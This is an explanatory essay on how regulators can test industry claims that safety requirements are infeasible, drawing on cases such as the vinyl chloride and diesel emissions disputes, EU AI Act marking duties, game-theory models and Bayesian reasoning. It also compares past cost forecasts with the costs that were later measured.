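# How to judge industry claims that a safety requirement is technically infeasible

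## What a claim of infeasibility says, and what the law asks

When a firm claims that a safety requirement is infeasible, it means that it cannot meet the requirement at all, or cannot meet it by the deadline, across all its products, or at a cost it can bear. Carmakers have made such claims about exhaust limits, chemical companies about standards for the air inside their factories, and online platforms about rules on illegal posts. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now make them about safeguards on their models. Firms make these claims to regulators while a rule is being drafted, to courts once it is final, and to newspapers at both stages.

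Some claims of infeasibility are true. A regulator who accepts a false one, a mistake called a wrong grant, relaxes a rule that firms could have met and leaves the people it should have protected in danger. Rejecting a true claim is a wrong denial, and enforcing a rule that firms cannot meet may close plants or take useful products off the market with no benefit. The regulator usually has to decide before anyone has tried to comply, and the firm knows its own plant far better than the regulator does. It helps to find out exactly what the firm is claiming before weighing any evidence.

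### Seven claims under one word

People use "infeasible" to make at least seven different claims. Each needs its own evidence, and a fact that refutes one may not refute another.

| Claim | What the firm means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No design could ever reach the result | An existence proof, meaning one working case; or a flaw in the argument for impossibility |
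| Not yet achieved | Nobody has reached the result so far | An existence proof from anywhere, including another industry |
| Not by the deadline | The firm could comply, but later | A schedule of the remaining steps that fits the time allowed |
| Not across the range | Some products or operations can comply and others cannot | Results from the hardest cases |
| Too costly | The firm could comply, at a price that it or its customers could not bear | A costing based on the cheapest known method |
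| Harmful to the product or to other goals | The safeguard works, but it spoils the product or creates a new danger | Measurements of the side effect at the required level |
| Impossible for one firm alone | The firm lacks the means, or rivals who skip the safeguard would take its customers | Suppliers who sell the means; a rule that binds the rivals too |

Much of the confusion comes from treating a claim in one row as if it belonged in another. "Nobody has done this" was true of every safeguard before someone first did it, but people can easily hear it as "nobody can". Claims of strict impossibility are rarer, although researchers have published proofs of impossibility about watermarking, the hidden marking of AI output. Regulators can also confuse the rows. A regulator who finds a single working prototype has disproved the claim that nobody can do it, but has learned very little about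 cost or about the rest of the firm's products.

The last row covers two different complaints. A firm may lack the money or engineers to comply, or it may have both but fear that less careful rivals will undercut it. It is odd to oppose a rule that binds every firm out of fear of rivals, because that fear is a good argument for such a rule.

### Putting a claim in testable form

Nobody can test an infeasibility claim until the firm states the level of performance it says it cannot reach, the deadline, the products or operations covered, and the cost and side effects it would accept. Few public statements include most of these details.

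In 1974, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, proposed that workers should breathe "no detectable level" of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make the plastic polyvinyl chloride (PVC). The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, an advocacy group's collection of warnings from the time, quotes a representative of Hooker Chemical and Plastics, who replied that the company's technical experts firmly believed "we could not continue to operate our plants" and meet the standard.

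Which plants, and which jobs in them? By when? With or without respirators? At what price would the company have changed its mind? A testable version might run as follows:

> We cannot bring average exposure over an eight-hour shift down to 1 part per million in more than half of the job classifications at our PVC plants by January 1, 1976, using ventilation, better seals and machine cleaning but no respirators. This would be true even if we spent 2 cents per pound of resin and accepted a 5 percent loss of output.

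I invented the date, the share of jobs, the spending and the lost output, since Hooker's statement contained no such figures. But with details like these, an inspector could measure exposure job by job, an engineer could price the equipment, and a rival plant running at 1 part per million would be evidence against the claim. The company would also be conceding that half of the jobs can comply, so the claim is no reason to exempt that half.

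Regulators should be just as precise. The meaning of "no detectable level" depends on how sensitive the instrument is. OSHA had in mind methods sensitive to 1 part per million, give or take 50 percent. In the final rule, it replaced the phrase with an average limit of 1 part per million over eight hours and allowed peaks of up to 5 parts per million for no more than 15 minutes. The source is *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), a ruling on the standard by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court.

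### Rules that go beyond existing products

The final vinyl chloride limit was a performance standard, which sets the result to be reached and leaves the method to the firm. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, writes that such standards normally specify a test as well as a target, so that a firm may submit any design that passes. This makes an infeasibility claim harder to sustain. The firm has to argue that every method of reaching the result fails, including methods its own engineers have not tried, whereas under a rule that prescribes a particular device it need only show that the device fails.

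Some performance standards are also technology-forcing. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define technology forcing as a regulator's strategy of mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which led to the disputed 1975 limits on car exhaust. Under such a law, firms cannot object that nobody has met the standard yet, because lawmakers knew that when they wrote the rule. The remaining questions are whether firms can meet the standard in time and for all their products, and how much it would cost.

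Sometimes a company can prove that a requirement is infeasible and still lose in court. Johnson describes *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court held that states could impose emission limits even when no feasible means of compliance existed, if national air quality standards made those limits necessary.

A technology-forcing rule may also fail for reasons unrelated to engineering. Gerard and Lave compared the exhaust limits with a 1969 mandate for airbags. Regulators forced carmakers to adopt catalytic converters, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They attribute the difference to politics and to how regulators implemented the mandates, not to the complexity or cost of the devices. So a missed deadline is weak evidence that the deadline was impossible to meet.

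Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a US federal vehicle safety standard must be "practicable", meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms. Practicability covers both technical ability and economic factors. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court held that regulators could require technology still under development. A carmaker that claims a standard is impracticable therefore has to explain why it could not develop the missing equipment in the time allowed, or why the cost would be unreasonable. It can also challenge the test, because it cannot show whether it meets a standard if different laboratories would get different results.

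### Vinyl chloride: what industry predicted and what happened

US workplace law is worded differently. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor, acting through OSHA, must set the limit on a toxic substance that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". If a firm sues, OSHA must support the limit with substantial evidence, meaning evidence a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The vinyl chloride standard was an early and severe test of this wording.

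In January 1974 the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The limit on vinyl chloride was then 500 parts per million of air. OSHA cut it to 50 in April as an emergency measure. Days later, a study sponsored by the industry's trade association found the same cancer in mice at 50 parts per million, and OSHA proposed cutting the limit to the lowest level that instruments could detect.

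Joseph Fath, a vice president of the manufacturer Tenneco, told OSHA's hearings that the proposed vinyl chloride level was "unrealistic and impossible", according to Rolman's (1974) Washington Post article, *Vinyl Chloride Coasts On Safety Seen High*. He expected that reaching a level five times higher would take two to three years and at least $10 million. The industry also warned that 2.2 million jobs would be lost if the fabrication of vinyl chloride shut down. It proposed a weaker rule, which the Wall Street Journal reported that week would still have allowed a ceiling of 10 parts per million in 1977 at plants handling the raw gas.

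OSHA's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, largely agreed with the manufacturers. According to the Second Circuit, Snell reported that engineering might not or could not bring the average below 2 to 5 parts per million in plants that made vinyl chloride, or below 10 to 15 in plants that turned it into PVC. It estimated that vinyl chloride, then 7.41 cents a pound, would cost 7.69 cents at the 2-to-5 level and 12.71 cents at the no-detectable level.

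OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million anyway. It acknowledged that it had no evidence that any plant had reached that level. It also had no evidence that any plant had installed every available control, so all forecasts, including its own, were partly guesswork. OSHA accepted that plants would not reach 1 part per million for every job in the near future, but predicted that they would in time do so for "most job classifications most of the time". Its main evidence was the trend at Goodrich, which had brought several PVC plants down from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 within months. Workers would wear respirators where engineering controls fell short.

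OSHA and the manufacturers were closer on the testable claims than the speeches suggested. Neither expected engineering alone to bring every job to 1 part per million soon. The manufacturers took this as proof that the rule was infeasible, while OSHA saw it as a reason to give respirators to workers in jobs still above that level.

The manufacturers sued and lost in January 1975. The judges thought that the firms "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had some grounds for saying so, since firms had made similar predictions about the emergency limit of 50 and then made vast improvements within weeks. Many PVC makers also still sent workers inside reactor vessels to chip residue off the walls, while others cleaned theirs by machine or with high-pressure water. The judges added that a firm could apply to the Secretary for relief if it proved that it was unable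 to comply for reasons beyond its control. Still, *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a comment published at the time in the Environmental Law Reporter, described the court's treatment of feasibility as almost cursory. That seems fair, because without the respirators the finding of feasibility would have rested mainly on a promising trend.

Two decades later, the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of the US Congress, reviewed the rule's results in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). It found that the main industries had reached full compliance within 18 months. They had spent $228 million to $278 million, while OSHA's consultant had forecast about $1 billion. Production capacity fell only modestly, and the study found little evidence of financial strain. Most of the methods firms used were ones people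 had discussed in 1974: reducing leaks, improving ventilation, redesigning reactors and automating. One new method was a "stripping" process, which a company commercialized within a year of the rule and which both improved the production of PVC resin and lowered exposure.

This record counts against the people who said "impossible", but it proves less than people often assume. "Full compliance" meant compliance with a rule that allowed respirators where engineering failed, so the outcome does not show that Snell was wrong about what engineering alone could do in every job. OSHA also had less success with lead. In 1978 it limited lead to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air and gave secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap, five years to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most of these plants were still above the old limit of 200 in 1994. The new smelting methods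 that OSHA had counted on had not arrived.

Even in the lead case, we cannot tell whether the smelters were unable to meet the limit or never made the attempt that the rule required. They had invested no more than $20 million in compliance, while OSHA had expected about $150 million (both in 1992 dollars). They relied heavily on respirators and hygiene programs instead.

### Whether cost must be weighed against benefit

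The vinyl chloride ruling did not settle how far a firm could rely on cost to argue that a standard was infeasible. That question arose in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), in which the cotton industry challenged OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the industry's argument that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the standard's costs and its benefits. The majority held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable.

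A firm cannot defeat such a limit by proving that its costs exceed its benefits. It must show that the industry cannot meet the limit, or attack OSHA's finding that the industry would remain viable if it did. The test also restrains the regulator. OSHA turned down a union request for a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic meter because the industry lacked the technology to meet it, and set separate limits of 200 for yarn making, 750 for weaving and 500 for most other work. A regulator can split the range of operations in this way to answer a claim that a limit is infeasible across the whole range. The burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce the evidence or lose, depended on the question. OSHA had to support feasibility for the industry, but an employer who wanted to be excused from engineering controls in its own mill had to establish that they were infeasible there.

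British law does weigh costs, with a thumb on the scale. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Board argued that shoring up the roadway was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that this phrase is narrower than "physically possible". The employer must set the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble, and escapes the duty only by showing a gross disproportion between them. If *C* is the sacrifice and *R* the value of the risk removed, the employer must act unless

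*C* > *k* × *R*,

where *k* is comfortably greater than 1. The judges fixed no value for *k*. Suppose a measure costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £1 million. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would excuse the employer. Under *Edwards* the employer might still have to pay, depending on whether three to one counts as gross. Under *Donovan* the ratio would not matter at all. The employer in *Edwards* also carries the burden of proof throughout, so it has to bring figures for both sides of the comparison. The Coal Board had not done so, and it lost.

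### "As far as this is technically feasible"

The same problem arises for software under the European Union's AI Act. If a company provides an AI system that produces text, pictures, sound or video, Article 50(2) obliges it to mark that output in a way that software can read, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be reliable, robust, effective and compatible with other systems "as far as this is technically feasible". The Article also makes allowance for the kind of content, what the marking costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

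On a plain reading, the qualification applies to the quality of the marking, not to the duty to mark. A provider may argue that no available mark survives heavy editing, but it must still mark its output.

The European Commission tried to define the phrase in draft guidelines of May 2026. According to the law firm Covington, the draft treats a solution as technically feasible if a provider could implement it with currently available technology and methods, within the specific technical architecture and operating environment. Feasibility is an "objective notion" that does not vary with a provider's resources. Covington infers that a small provider could not plead infeasibility merely because compliance would be expensive for it. Cost still counts under the Article itself, so the natural way to reconcile the two is to consider what a method costs in general rather than one company's finances.

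On that definition, the European wording is stricter than the American toward a struggling firm but more lenient toward an industry as a whole. A provider who can show that nobody has yet built a sufficiently robust mark has a real defense under Article 50(2). The vinyl chloride manufacturers failed with the equivalent argument against the American limit of 1 part per million.

Anyone relying on the definition needs the final wording in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on July 20. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the guidelines are not binding, though the Commission intends them to shape enforcement by national authorities. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have also confirmed a code of practice as an adequate way to demonstrate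 compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). This makes a blanket claim of infeasibility harder to sustain, because a provider now has to say which of the code's measures it cannot carry out, and why.

The duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, gave older systems until December 2. The lawmakers' stated reason was to let providers adapt without disrupting the market, which concerns timing rather than technical feasibility. The Commission had proposed a later deadline of February 2, 2027, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. The extra four months were not a conditional extension, which would have set an interim standard and milestones as well as an end date.

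The same amending law also contains stricter wording. Since December 2, 2026, providers may not market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Read literally, this means that a provider whose safeguards are the best in existence but still do not work well enough must keep the system off the market, even though it has proved its infeasibility claim.

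## Why a firm's own word is weak evidence

The firm holds most of the evidence about whether it can meet a rule, since its engineers know which methods they tried and which they dropped. A regulator who demands to see the work will still struggle to judge it. In *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, an economic study of how to make firms invest in cleaner technology, Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005) cite research as a clear example of investment that nobody can verify in court. A firm can always say that it was unable to get the full benefit from what it spent.

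The firm also gains if the regulator believes its claim. Each year of delay postpones the spending, and if the regulator eventually relaxes the rule, the firm may never have to spend the money. The firm may be honest, but it has a reason to call the requirement infeasible whether or not that is true.

### When it pays to be unready

Suppose a firm can develop a safeguard at a cost of *C*. If it does not, and the rule takes effect anyway, it loses *F* through fines, lost sales or a rushed and expensive fix. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator relaxes the rule on finding the firm unready. Developing the safeguard costs *C* for certain, while holding back costs nothing with probability *p* and *F* with probability 1 − *p*. So the firm develops the safeguard only if

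*C* < (1 − *p*)*F*.

Suppose *C* is $100 million and *F* is $400 million. If *p* is 0.5, holding back costs the firm $200 million on average, so it develops the safeguard. If *p* is 0.8, holding back costs only $80 million on average, so the firm does not develop it. The firm's choice changes at *p* = 0.75. The engineering is the same in both cases, so the firm could have built the safeguard either way.

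When *p* is 0.8, the firm eventually tells the regulator that it cannot meet the deadline, and by then the claim is true. A regulator who checks the claim by looking at what the firm has ready will find it correct, but would learn more by asking what the firm did with the time it had.

The model is crude because it assumes that development always succeeds and that customers pay nothing extra for the safeguard. The firm will give up at a lower *p* if success is uncertain, and at a higher *p* if customers will pay extra.

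Firms facing the same rule may also disagree about *p*. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in exhaust controls after the Clean Air Act of 1970. *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh, Michie and colleagues, 2008) cites Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may not have done so because it doubted that regulators would enforce the Act.

A firm's chance of relief also depends on whether its rivals are ready. A regulator can bar one unready carmaker's models while its rivals supply the customers, but barring every carmaker's models would shut down the industry. Suppose *p* is 0.5 for a firm that fails alone and 0.8 if all of them fail. Each firm will then develop the safeguard only if it expects its rivals to be ready, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling. But the firms would all prefer to fail together, since each would then expect to lose $80 million instead of spending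 $100 million on the safeguard. This gives them a motive to conspire, though they could reach the same outcome without doing so.

A firm that invests first also risks spending *C* for nothing, because the regulator may relax the rule to suit the slowest firm. Ford faced this risk in the dispute over the 1975 exhaust limits because it was ahead of General Motors. Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose taxing firms that have not invested and paying the proceeds to those that have, so that a firm gains by investing when others do not.

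### What economists have found

Economists have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, lets the firm choose how much work to do early, when it is cheap, and how much to leave until the standard is about to bind. Early work costs *a* times the square of the amount done, and late work costs *b* times the square, with *b* larger than *a*. In the game's final round, the firm does a fraction *k* of the early work that would be best for society:

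*k* = (1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*) / [*a* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

The share of the ideal early work that the firm does, *k*, falls from 1 when relief is impossible to 0 when relief is certain. If late work is twice as expensive as early work, the firm does 75 percent of the ideal early work when the probability of relief, *p*, is 0.5, and 43 percent when *p* is 0.8. So the prospect of relief can matter even if the firm doesn't abandon the safeguard, because the firm may start late and do too little.

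Kleit's example is the fuel economy standards that Congress set for American cars in 1975. Carmakers asked for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only as the affected model years began. By then it was too late to redesign the cars, so without relief the companies would have had to change the mix of cars they sold, which was a more expensive way to comply.

Carmakers did install pollution controls in the 1970s, after much complaint and some delay, although this reasoning might suggest that governments never enforce such standards and firms never prepare for them. Kleit's explanation is that granting relief also has a drawback for the government, because firms then expect more relief and stop preparing.

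Whether firms act together also makes a large difference. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modeled an industry whose firms decide jointly how much to invest. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarizes Yao's finding that the industry has an incentive to invest too little if the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry could achieve.

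Puller then adds competition. In this model, a firm that innovates invites a stricter standard, which raises its own costs but may raise its rivals' costs more. A monopolist has no rivals, so it lacks this reason to innovate. When the regulator could revise the standard afterwards, Puller's monopolist invested nothing, and the regulator settled for a 77 percent cut in pollution per unit of output, compared with 90 percent when it could commit in advance. With two competing firms, the lack of commitment lowered the cut only from 98 to 97 percent, because if one firm held back, the other could innovate and raise the first firm's costs.

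This protection weakens when rivals can copy each other's advances. In Puller's model, investment by the two competitors fell by three-quarters when 60 percent of each firm's advance leaked to the other, and to zero when 80 percent did. Puller warns that these figures depend on the equations chosen, and the paper does not test them against data. Still, the results suggest that a regulator should worry most about an industry whose members share their technology or agree on how fast to develop it.

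### The 1969 suit over exhaust controls

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under antitrust law. The suit alleged "hindering and delaying" of antipollution devices as far back as 1953, according to Time's report that month, *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The government charged the companies with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices, and in buying patents on them from others, according to the district court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969).

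The carmakers also shared patents on such devices under a cross-licensing agreement dating from 1955. A company gains little by inventing first if it cannot keep the invention from its rivals, and this is the condition under which the competitors in Puller's model stop investing.

The suit ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and enforces, so it is weak evidence of what the companies did. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, there was no trial, and the companies admitted nothing. Several states and cities wanted an admission of liability, which would have helped them sue for three times their losses, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. The companies also had a reasonable defense for working together because, as Time noted, the federal government had encouraged it. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the district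 court's ruling the following March.

The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982). A looser version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), allowed joint statements but still barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing devices or agreeing not to file individual statements with regulators. So if one carmaker thought a limit was feasible, the others could not bind it to keep quiet.

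The 1982 version also ordered the trade association to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of technical reports that the carmakers had prepared or exchanged before the settlement. The list includes an eight-page Toyota paper on catalytic converters for emission control, dated August 1968, two years before Congress passed the Clean Air Act. The title shows that the industry had relevant reports that the regulator lacked, though not that the converters worked.

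### The 2021 decision on diesel exhaust

The European case is better established because the companies acknowledged their part in it. In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded for more than five years over how they cleaned diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

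In June 2009, the companies agreed on small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometers, with a capacity of 8 to 10 liters for most carmakers. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish text of its official summary, states that they knew a larger dose could clean beyond the legal standard in some real driving conditions. They signaled to one another that they would not aim to do better than the law required. EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) quotes Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, as saying that they "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required". Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

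The companies were not claiming that any rule was infeasible, but their case is relevant because a regulator considering a stricter limit looks for products that already beat the current one. If every manufacturer agrees to stop at the legal minimum, the regulator will find none, and "nobody has achieved this" will be true for reasons unrelated to engineering.

The decision is easy to overstate. The companies never settled on a uniform tank, and the tanks they fitted stayed much larger than those they had discussed. Smaller tanks also saved space and weight, and therefore fuel. The Commission dropped a similar charge about particle filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, a legal analysis. It also had no indication that the companies had coordinated on the illegal devices that cheat emission tests, as Reed Smith's *EC imposes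 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) notes.

European law was also more permissive than the original American decree about companies taking a common position. The European Commission's competition department told the companies in a letter (*Case AT.40178*, 2021) that it saw no reason to investigate their common position on future emissions laws, provided that they did not use it to coordinate what they sold. A European regulator may therefore receive a single statement that a whole industry has legally agreed on.

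### How far a claim should move a regulator

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to weigh such a statement. Suppose that 20 percent of proposed safety rules are truly infeasible. Firms say so in 95 percent of those cases, but they also say so about 60 percent of the rules that they could meet. Out of 100 rules, 20 are infeasible and draw 19 claims, while the other 80 draw 48. So only 19 of the 67 claims are true:

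*P*(infeasible | claim) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.28.

The firm's claim is weak evidence. It has raised the probability that the rule is infeasible from 20 percent to 28 percent, so the regulator should still think the rule is probably feasible.

The most important figure is the 60 percent, the share of rules firms could meet but would still call infeasible. If that share were only 10 percent, a firm's claim would raise the probability that a rule is infeasible to 70 percent. Studies that compare past industry estimates with what happened can help a regulator choose a realistic figure, and penalties for false statements might lower it.

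Firms' silence tells us more about whether a rule is feasible than their complaints do. On the original figures, firms stay silent about one infeasible rule and 32 feasible ones, so if nobody objects to a rule, the probability that it is infeasible falls to 3 percent. A firm's statement is much stronger evidence when it goes against the firm's interest.

More firms making the same claim doesn't always mean more evidence. If four firms made the claim independently, the probability would rise to 61 percent, but if they all signed a statement written by their trade association, it might stay at 28 percent. Firms with the same motive will tend to say the same thing even without an agreement, so the true figure is probably closer to 28 percent. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask each firm for its own statement.

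Other evidence can move the probability that the requirement is infeasible much further than a firm's claim does. If outside engineers inspect the firm's records and find a serious attempt that failed, the probability rises from 28 to 76 percent, assuming they would find this in 80 percent of infeasible cases and 10 percent of feasible ones. If instead a rival's product passes the required test, the probability falls from 28 to about 5 percent, assuming this happens in 40 percent of feasible cases and in 5 percent of infeasible ones, because the test was flawed or the rival's product was an easier case. These findings have a large effect because each is eight times as likely in one case as in the other, whereas a bare claim is almost as likely in both. All these numbers are illustrative.

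### Witnesses with other interests

Some of the firms that wrongly say they can't meet a requirement believe it. Engineers are far more likely to be blamed for promising a device that then fails in a million cars than for doubting one that later works. In the vinyl chloride dispute, OSHA's own consultant had no plants to protect and still largely agreed with the manufacturers. Even when sincere, this caution makes a firm's unsupported claim weaker evidence, because it is another reason firms will call feasible rules infeasible. It therefore also raises the 60 percent.

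Engineers have taken different sides on regulation. Breitscheidel and Gersbach cite work by Weimann on a "cartel of silence" among engineers that prevents governments from tightening rules. But Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes how Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, argued for the 1970 Clean Air Act. Myers reasoned that individual buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car, so the government had to shape the market.

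Regulators often ask rivals and suppliers for a second opinion. They are useful witnesses because they know the technology and have no reason to protect the complaining firm, but they may gain from a strict rule. Puller recounts that Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency standards. The chemical company DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons and supported an international phaseout, which would be more costly for smaller producers without substitutes. *For Safety or Profit* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, shows more generally how companies obtain stricter standards for their own products by choosing what scientific information to supply.

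Witnesses with these interests can still give accurate evidence. Whirlpool's refrigerators and DuPont's chemicals existed, and a regulator could test them. A regulator should give less weight to these witnesses' claims about what it cannot test, especially the price and how soon the rest of the industry could do the same.

In June 1991, for example, the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator research indicating that refiners could change certain properties of gasoline fairly cheaply to reduce emissions. That November, the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with Unocal's formula. Unocal had applied for a patent six months before its presentation and, according to Puller, did not mention it. In January 1995, about a year and a half before the standards took effect, the company announced that it would collect royalties. Courts later ruled that refiners who infringed the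 patent owed Unocal 5.75 cents a gallon. Unocal may have been right about the chemistry, but the regulator's cost estimate did not include the royalties.

A supplier has a similar reason to be optimistic about delivery. If the regulator adopts the rule, the supplier gains customers who have to buy, and it may lose little if the equipment arrives late. A signed contract with a delivery date and a penalty for missing it is therefore better evidence than a presentation at a hearing.

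Regulators have interests too. Kleit assumes, but does not show, that an agency will always prefer to enforce its standard, because its head would have to explain any retreat to the legislators who fought for the rule and oversee the agency's budget. The same arithmetic applies to an agency's claims. If an agency would declare a rule feasible in 95 percent of cases where the rule is feasible and 60 percent of cases where it is not, its declaration lowers the probability of infeasibility only from 20 percent to 14 percent.

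## How past cost forecasts compared with what happened

It is hard to count how often firms call a rule infeasible and then meet it, because few of these claims are precise enough to score. Cost forecasts are easier to check because they include numbers. Economists have compared the costs forecast before a rule took effect (ex ante) with the costs estimated afterwards (ex post). The results are often summarized as showing that rules cost less than predicted, which is usually true of total costs. But costs can be low because firms did not fully comply, and much of the research tests regulators' forecasts rather than firms'.

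### What happened to 25 forecasts

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found 25 rules whose cost an agency had forecast and someone, usually an independent researcher, had later measured. Eighteen came from OSHA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), four from California and three from other countries. The paper leaves out industry's own forecasts because firms may overstate costs on purpose.

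They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's own margin of error or, where the agency had given a single number, within 25 percent of that number. For each rule, they scored the forecasts of how much pollution it would remove, the cost per unit removed, and the total cost.

| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
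| Pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Harrington and colleagues write in their abstract that six forecasts of total cost were too low, but their rule-by-rule results show only two, and six is the number of unit cost forecasts that were too low. A journal version under the same title, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), covers 28 rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of them and too low for 3.

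Total cost is roughly unit cost multiplied by the amount of work done, so a forecast of the total can be wrong even if the unit cost was right. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to install a $200,000 filter, for a total of $20 million. If only 60 plants install it, the total is $12 million, and the agency's forecast was $8 million too high even though its estimate of the filter's price was correct.

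Of the 12 rules whose total cost was overestimated, only seven also had their unit cost overestimated. The unit cost forecast was accurate for two and too low for three. One of those three was OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, where firms spent far less than forecast mainly because many did not fully comply. Another was the lead standard, where smelters relied on respirators. In such cases the public paid less but also got less protection, and a firm that had objected to the unit cost would have had a valid point.

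### Why costs came in below forecast

When forecasts of unit cost were too high, the usual reason was that they had left out an innovation. Agencies tend to base their estimates on equipment that firms can already buy, partly because a court may ask them to prove that it exists. In 1990, analysts of new limits on sulfur dioxide from power plants assumed that scrubbers, which wash the gas out of the smoke, would remove 80 to 85 percent of it, but they typically removed about 95 percent. Experiments at some plants also showed that old boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulfur coal, rather than the 5 percent that analysts had assumed.

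People also adapt in simpler ways. Before the US government limited the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers took precautions, and only three cows died.

Harrington and colleagues point out, in industry's favor, that when a regulator postpones a rule after firms protest, the firms may use the extra time to find a cheaper way to comply. Their forecast may have been about right for the original date. So when a deadline has been postponed, a low final cost is poor evidence that a firm exaggerated when it said it could not meet the original one.

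The way agencies work also leads them to overestimate costs. They often soften a rule shortly before issuing it and don't recalculate the cost. Some deliberately estimate the maximum cost, because a court could strike down the rule if the figure were too low. Agencies also hear quickly from firms when a forecast is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high.

Public works show the opposite pattern. Stadiums and weapons programs are notorious for costing more than forecast, and both the officials and the contractors want these projects to go ahead. Forecasts seem to err in whichever direction no one involved has a reason to challenge.

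### Firms' forecasts and regulators' forecasts

There is less evidence on firms' own forecasts, but it points more consistently to overestimates. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of industry forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost. Harrington and colleagues doubted this study because it sometimes compared a forecast with a later forecast instead of the outcome, and because it did not properly account for what firms would have done without the rule.

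A fairer test compares both sides' forecasts for the same rules. The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett did this for EPA in 1980, using capital spending under five rules. According to Simpson, industry's forecast was too high for four rules and EPA's for three. Anderson and Sherwood's *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (2002) compared forecasts for fuel and vehicle rules with later changes in price. Everyone's forecasts tended to be too high, but EPA's were the closest.

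*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) gives cost forecasts for the 1981 car exhaust limits. EPA expected a car to cost $388 more than a 1979 model, General Motors $529 more and Ford $596 more, all in 2002 dollars. The paper also reports an EPA study of such forecasts, which found that EPA's own were generally within 20 percent of the actual cost, while manufacturers' ranged from 50 percent below it to 140 percent above it.

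EPA was evaluating its own forecasts in that comparison, so its good result deserves some suspicion. The manufacturers' forecasts were less reliable than EPA's, with some too high and others far too low.

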